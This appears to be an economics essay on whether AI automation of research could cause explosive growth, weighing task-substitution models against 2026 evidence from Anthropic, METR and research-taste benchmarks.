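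They also report that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, so the same machine worker would have cost nearly $4 million twenty years earlier. At that price, even perfect software would not have replaced many researchers. In a similar model, Trammell and Korinek show that firms build no robot workers until wages are high enough relative to the cost of a robot. Growth before that point gives little indication of what happens afterwards.

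These arguments explain why AI could have effects that sequencers and layout software did not, but they do not show that 13 or 20 percent is the right threshold. Unlike older machines, a general machine can move to whichever automated task is scarcest, but it leaves the remaining human tasks as slow as before. If those tasks are essential, generality leads to an explosion only if it lets machines take over nearly all tasks, or take over the remaining ones faster and faster.

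Trammell and Korinek also see no sign in economic data that the change has begun. Capital and labor still complement each other, growth is not rising, and information technology's share of the capital stock is not increasing rapidly. They caution that such data might give very little warning of a takeoff that started in research.

### Weak links and the speed of automation

If σ is below 1, the historical puzzle largely disappears, because growth depends on the rate of automation and no fixed share of automated tasks sets off an explosion. In chip design, for example, faster layout adds little once other tasks are what slow engineers down.

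Explosive growth is still possible. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation advances fast enough. The growth formula for a constant automation rate shows roughly how fast that is. Let a be the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over whenever the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. The automation rate is then a times the growth rate of ideas, and it adds a/(1 − σ) percent to research input for each 1 percent of new ideas. If machines are plentiful, growth accelerates when this exceeds the research difficulty, which means

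a > (1 − φ)(1 − σ)

If laboratories automated as fast as other businesses, Jones and Tonetti's automation rate of 1.7 percent and an idea growth rate of 1.3 percent imply that a is about 1.3. The threshold for explosive growth is about 3.4 when σ is 0.3 and research difficulty is 4.9, the value that allows for past automation. To reach that threshold, automation would have to respond to new ideas about 2.6 times as strongly as it has in the past.

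The same calculation suggests why progress in chips did not become explosive. Suppose machines took over 4.2 percent of the remaining chip research tasks each year, the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for production in the computer and electronics industry. If σ was 0.3, automation added 6 percentage points to the annual growth of research input, while the growing number of researchers added about 7. Even at this fast rate, automation supplied less than half of the growth in research input, so it could not have sustained the pace of progress by itself, let alone accelerated it.

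General AI could raise a, because one improvement in a general system can make it capable of many tasks in many fields. But sustained explosive growth would require a to stay above the threshold as machines reached the hardest tasks. If those tasks are much harder to automate than the rest, growth could accelerate for a time and then slow down.

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is likely if full automation is possible. They consider an economy that automates the same number of tasks every year, for example 1 percent of all the tasks people could do in 2020. Because fewer human tasks are left each year, the automation rate x keeps rising. The table compares this economy with one that has a constant automation rate of 1 percent. In both cases σ is 0.5, machines are plentiful and nothing else improves.

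| Year | Tasks left to people, same number automated each year | Growth | Tasks left to people, same fraction of the remainder automated each year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| 50 | 50% | 4% | 61% | 2% |
| 75 | 25% | 8% | 47% | 2% |
| 90 | 10% | 20% | 41% | 2% |
| 95 | 5% | 40% | 39% | 2% |

On the path in the left half of the table, most of the extra growth comes near the end, when machines remove the last bottlenecks, so decades of moderate growth are no evidence against a later explosion. But the American record does not look like the early part of this path. If Jones and Tonetti's shares are right, people's share of tasks fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023. If the number of tasks automated each year had stayed constant, automation's contribution to growth would have risen to about three and a half times its 1950 level. In their data,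 the number of tasks automated each year instead fell by more than half.

That decline has to stop for the explosion that Erdil and Besiroglu describe to happen. They argue that it could, because estimates of how much more computing power the hardest tasks require than the easiest usually suggest a gap that would take no more than 30 or 40 years to close. The history of tractors and spreadsheets provides little evidence for or against this claim about AI.

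Even if automation never becomes complete, its speed affects how fast output grows. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output can rise a hundredfold if people keep a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0.5. If that rise were spread evenly over 18 years or more, growth would be below 30 percent a year. Past automation had the same kind of effect much more slowly. With σ at 0.3, the fall in the human share since 1950 raised effective labor about sixfold, or about 2.5 percent a year. The same increase over ten years instead of 73 would have meant growth of about 20 percent a year.

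The gain is much smaller if people keep more of the work, for instance because companies can't trust AI systems with important decisions. If people keep a quarter of the tasks and σ is a third, output can rise only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could prevent explosive growth.

Machines may also improve slowly at some tasks after taking them over. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have made modest gains and face physical limits on their efficiency. An economy that needs both computing and energy can automate every task and still be held back by energy.

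### Population growth and limits on research

Writing alone in 2021, Davidson attributed steady growth mainly to a change around 1880, when more output stopped leading to more people. The stock of machines still grew with output, but machines did too little of the work to keep growth accelerating. He thought it about 75 percent likely that population growth has ultimately driven the steady growth since then, as semi-endogenous models imply.

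Davidson found it surprisingly hard to explain why growth should be exactly exponential, because in most theories a slight change in one parameter makes growth either explode or fade away. He therefore suspects that the period of steady growth is only a transition. On this view, there is no deep reason why automation has not raised growth. Growth might slow as population growth slows, unless machines take over enough of the work to restore the old feedback.

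Erdil and Besiroglu also favor this account and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Trammell and Korinek emphasize weak links more. In their account, automation works like an improvement in labor until machines become close substitutes for people in general.

The two accounts are compatible, since a lack of population growth limits output only if machines cannot easily replace people. But population alone does not explain the history of chip research. With σ at 1 and a difficulty near 0.2, machines there should have been able to sustain explosive growth without any increase in the number of engineers, and weak links explain why they did not.

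Trammell and Korinek also describe theories in which more research input, from people or machines, does not raise growth much. Some experiments have to follow one another, so a thousand laboratories may not finish a line of research much sooner than a hundred. Competition can have a similar effect. If inventions arrive too quickly, each one is profitable only briefly before the next replaces it, so companies have less reason to invest in research. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines speed up the first stage of innovation but people must do the second. Faster machines then make the human stage less profitable, which can slow growth.

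These theories explain steady growth without relying on weak links, and they imply that even complete automation of research might not make growth explode. The evidence on research productivity does not rule them out. Bloom and colleagues' data show how much research effort has grown relative to progress, but this could be because ideas are getting harder to find or because additional researchers mostly duplicate one another's work. AI might reduce the duplication, since copies of one system can share what they learn more easily than separate teams of people. It would help less where each experiment has to wait for the result of the previous one.

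## Is AI now raising the rate at which research is automated?

Automation could speed up even if its rate was constant in the past. In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and the share rose far faster than the 1.7 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950. But these figures cover one small field, and there appear to be no comparable measurements for biology, chemistry or engineering. Productivity data do not yet show a change.

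### More automation, better machines and faster progress

AI can speed up research by taking over more tasks or by getting better at the tasks it already does. Only taking over more tasks raises the share of tasks automated, β. A field can also progress faster because it gains staff or money, so faster progress does not prove that automation has sped up.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses "capability" for the share of research tasks that AI can do. "Efficiency" is the amount and quality of work that each unit of computing delivers on those tasks. If an AI system that already writes a laboratory's code starts writing better code, efficiency rises and β stays the same. If the system also starts choosing the experiments, β rises.

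Tadepalli applies the constant-rate model to AI research, with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing. With unlimited computing, research output could grow at x/(1 − σ), as in the earlier formula. With a fixed stock of chips, it grows in the long run at that rate or at the growth rate of efficiency, whichever is lower.

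In Tadepalli's calibration, efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations, though published estimates of its growth differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the computing that experiments need. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that many models of AI improving itself include only efficiency. In these models, the supply of AI labor grows rapidly, but the AI does not become more intelligent.

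### How much of AI research does AI do?

The most direct figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company sorted its research and development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each. The rating scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

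Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, AI did at least large parts under close direction, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

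The implied automation rate depends on which level of AI involvement counts as automation. If AI only has to lead the work, the share left to people fell from about 99 to 74 percent in six months, a rate of almost 60 percent a year. If only full autonomy counts, the rate was zero. Jones and Tonetti would count a welding robot's welds as automated even though the robot has a supervisor, so requiring full autonomy is too strict for a comparison with their 1.7 percent. But six months of data from one company cannot establish a lasting rate. Anthropic also used AI to rate AI's work, a weakness it acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

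Tadepalli infers a much higher rate of automation from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, each doubling brings about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work within AI's reach. People's share of the work would then shrink by about 92 percent a year.

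AI companies cannot have handed over work at this rate. After three years, people would have had less than a thousandth of their original tasks left, but in August 2026 they still led about three quarters of the work at Anthropic. A test with clear instructions and a 50 percent pass mark measures what AI might do, and a company needs more than that before it stops assigning people to a task. Tadepalli's calculation also relies on an assumption about how much of research consists of very long tasks, and METR has few of these.

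### Faster coding at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that its code output in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa worked out what this implies about research as a whole. If coding and other research work are strong complements, researchers shift the time they save from coding to other work, so code output rises much less than coding speed. An eightfold rise in code output would then mean that coding had become at least 23 times as fast.

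The table extends the calculation to other values of σ, assuming that coding used to take half of researchers' time.

| σ between coding and other research work | Increase in coding speed | Increase in total research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.9 times |

The increase in coding speed varies enormously with σ, but research output rises a little less than threefold in every row. This suggests that AI's effect might be measured without knowing σ. The result assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code and that researchers divide their time well. Kwa presents the model as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

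As in Benjamin Jones's model, even infinitely fast coding would raise research output only fourfold if σ is 0.5. Any further gain would have to come from AI taking over other tasks.

### Has Anthropic's progress really doubled?

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

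The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that the use of AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

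Employees gave far higher figures. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Still, weak links could reconcile the two numbers. In Benjamin Jones's formula, with σ at 0.5, a twelvefold advantage on about 41 percent of the tasks doubles total progress.

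Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speedup could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR's own team disagreed on some points (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). The benchmarks cover work that is easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. The blogger thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores from released models alone are compatible with one jump in ability and no lasting change in pace.

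Even if progress did double, a one-off gain could explain it. Suppose faster coding multiplied effective research input by 2.7 in October 2025 and AI then automated nothing more. Tadepalli cites data showing that staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. In the idea production function, the effect of a one-off gain on the pace of progress fades quickly when research input is growing that fast. Progress would average about 1.8 times its old pace over the first year but slow to 1.4 times by the end of it. A lasting rise in the automation rate would keep the pace high, so another year or two of scores should help distinguish the two explanations.

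METR leans toward expecting continued acceleration. It saw no significant bottleneck in ideas, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study. It also heard that AI mostly assists researchers, with only some signs of a larger autonomous role in the future.

### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

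If AI takes over coding, deciding what to try becomes a more important weak link. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models on this skill, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

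The main measure is how much computing a model needs to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since, which is the clearest statistical break in any of the 2026 evidence.

It is not the same as a fivefold rise in the automation rate, because β rises only once, when a model becomes as good as the experts and a laboratory can hand over the choice of experiments. Any later improvement makes an already automated task more efficient. The quality of the final results has also doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without speeding up, even though models have recently become much quicker at reaching a good result.

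A laboratory would have strong reasons to give the task to AI. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly for salary. In large experiments, chips cost more than salaries. At Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 an hour, running 10,000 chips for 40 hours costs $1 million. A researcher who needed 2.3 times less computing would save more than half of that, if the advantage held at that scale.

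The tests were easier than real research in one respect, because the model received a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems and described the goal only in words, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance variation. None of 540 submissions contained a component new to the literature. In runs at least half as efficient as the experts', most submissions combined known methods, as did 72 percent of the experts' submissions. In less efficient runs, most followed an existing recipe.

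Models do less well at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposed AI safety studies. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5's choices matched the consensus of experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Human researchers' choices matched it 77 percent of the time, and guessing would match it 50 percent of the time. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

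### Proofs of open problems

In mathematics, AI has moved on to the central task of research. Hall and Myers note that it is now solving extremely complex open problems in quick succession.

A mathematician may spend years on such a problem, so this is a large amount of human work for machines to take over. These problems are also well suited to automation because a proof needs no laboratory or patients, and a computer can check it. Mathematicians had also already chosen the questions and agreed that they mattered.

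This progress suggests that the automation rate in mathematics has risen sharply, at least for a time, but it is weak evidence about the economy. Mathematicians are a small fraction of all researchers, and a new theorem may take decades to affect a product, if it ever does.

### What a higher automation rate would do

If the automation rate rose from 1.7 to 4 percent a year in all research and σ were 0.3, automation's contribution to the growth of effective research input would rise from 2.4 percent (1.7/0.7) to 5.7 percent (4/0.7). Dividing the extra 3.3 percentage points by the research difficulty gives the long-run effect on idea growth, which is about 1.1 points if the difficulty is 3.1 and 0.7 points if it is 4.9. The smaller figure fits the example better, because a past automation rate of 1.7 percent implies a difficulty of about 4.9.

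The effect would build up slowly. In the table, ideas grow by 1.3 percent a year before the change, and laboratories always have enough machines that people remain the bottleneck.

| Years after the rise | Idea growth, difficulty 4.9 | Ideas above old path, difficulty 4.9 | Idea growth, difficulty 3.1 | Ideas above old path, difficulty 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
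| 10 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| Long run | 2.0% | Keeps rising | 2.4% | Keeps rising |

A higher automation rate changes β gradually. Research input starts to grow faster, and the additional ideas accumulate over time. After ten years, the stock of ideas is only about 2 percent larger than it would otherwise be, whichever value for the difficulty is correct.

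A change confined to AI research would do much less. In software research, where the difficulty is about 1, an extra 3.3 points of research input growth would eventually add 3.3 points to the annual rate of progress. But software accounts for only about 2 percent of the American economy, so national productivity growth would rise by about 0.07 points, at most a tenth of the effect of the same change across all research. With σ below 1, even this contribution would shrink as software got cheaper.

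The larger effect requires AI to take over tasks in other fields. AI companies may help, because better general systems can work on chemistry or engineering as well as AI. But chemists still need someone or something to run reactions, and materials laboratories need samples. If the higher rate reached fields that produce half of productivity growth, and the rate in other fields did not change, the long-run gain would be roughly half as large, at 0.3 to 0.5 points. It would be smaller still if slow progress in those other fields limited the use of discoveries from the faster ones.

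### Delays between discovery and output

An idea adds nothing to output until somebody uses it. New software can reach millions of users within days, but a new drug must pass trials and gain approval. A new industrial process may have to wait until a factory replaces its equipment.

A pure delay postpones faster growth without reducing it. If discoveries speed up in 2026 and take 12 years to reach the market, output speeds up in 2038. The table's ten-year gain of about 2 percent would arrive in 2048 instead of 2036.

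Limited capacity is a more serious obstacle. Suppose AI doubles the number of promising drugs, but hospitals can run only 2 percent more trials each year. Most of the additional drugs must wait, and the number reaching patients grows by about 2 percent a year however quickly new ones are discovered. Shorter trials would help, as would better candidates. If one candidate in five succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. Faster discovery therefore helps medicine most if it also makes it easier to predict which drugs will work in people.

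Adoption can be slow even without regulators. Companies have to reorganize their work, as they did for electricity and computers, and decide who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes. Measured productivity can fall in the meantime, because employees spend hours on changes that have not yet raised output. AI companies face fewer of these obstacles than most, since they build the tools and can immediately test them on their own work. Anthropic's rise from less than 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is therefore a poor guide to how fast a hospital or a chemical company would change.

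### Is there a sign in the productivity data?

American output per hour grew faster than usual from 2023 to 2025, according to figures from Batten and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Automated research is an unlikely cause. The upswing began three years before Claude led even 1 percent of Anthropic's research, and the break in Jaffe and Sherburn's data came only in December 2025. Output per hour hardly rose in the first quarter of 2026, when AI's role in AI research was growing quickly, but one weak quarter is not evidence against an acceleration.

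TFP is a better measure of new ideas because it excludes the effect of extra equipment such as data centers. But it rises and falls with temporary changes in how intensively companies use their factories and staff.

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) proposed a wider set of tests. If computers were about to set off accelerating growth, productivity growth should be rising, capital should be earning a growing share of income, and information technology should make up a rapidly growing share of the capital stock. He concluded that such an acceleration was not near. Some indicators were moving in the right direction, but too slowly to bring it about for many decades. Trammell and Korinek's more recent reading of similar indicators, described in the previous section, was also negative.

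These tests would probably miss a moderate rise in the automation rate. In the table of idea growth, the higher rate raises annual growth by an average of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points over the first 20 years. If growth ordinarily varies by about 1.5 points from year to year, a 20-year average has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.7 points, so two decades of data would not reliably reveal the change, even with no delay between discovery and output. The kind of explosion Nordhaus had in mind would be much easier to detect.

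Research budgets could give an earlier signal. In the model where laboratories replace people as soon as machines become cheaper, the ratio of machine spending to payroll is proportional to the automation rate. If that rate rose from 1.7 to 4 percent and machines kept improving at the same speed, a laboratory that spent a third of its budget on machines would eventually spend 54 percent. The share would also rise if machines improved more slowly, so economists would need to track prices too.

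Task records would measure automation more directly. Epoch AI has compiled a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, with examples of each, as a first step toward measuring how AI performs on them. A similar list for drug discovery or materials science, updated every year with the staff hours spent on each task, would show whether the change at AI companies is reaching the research that most of the economy depends on.
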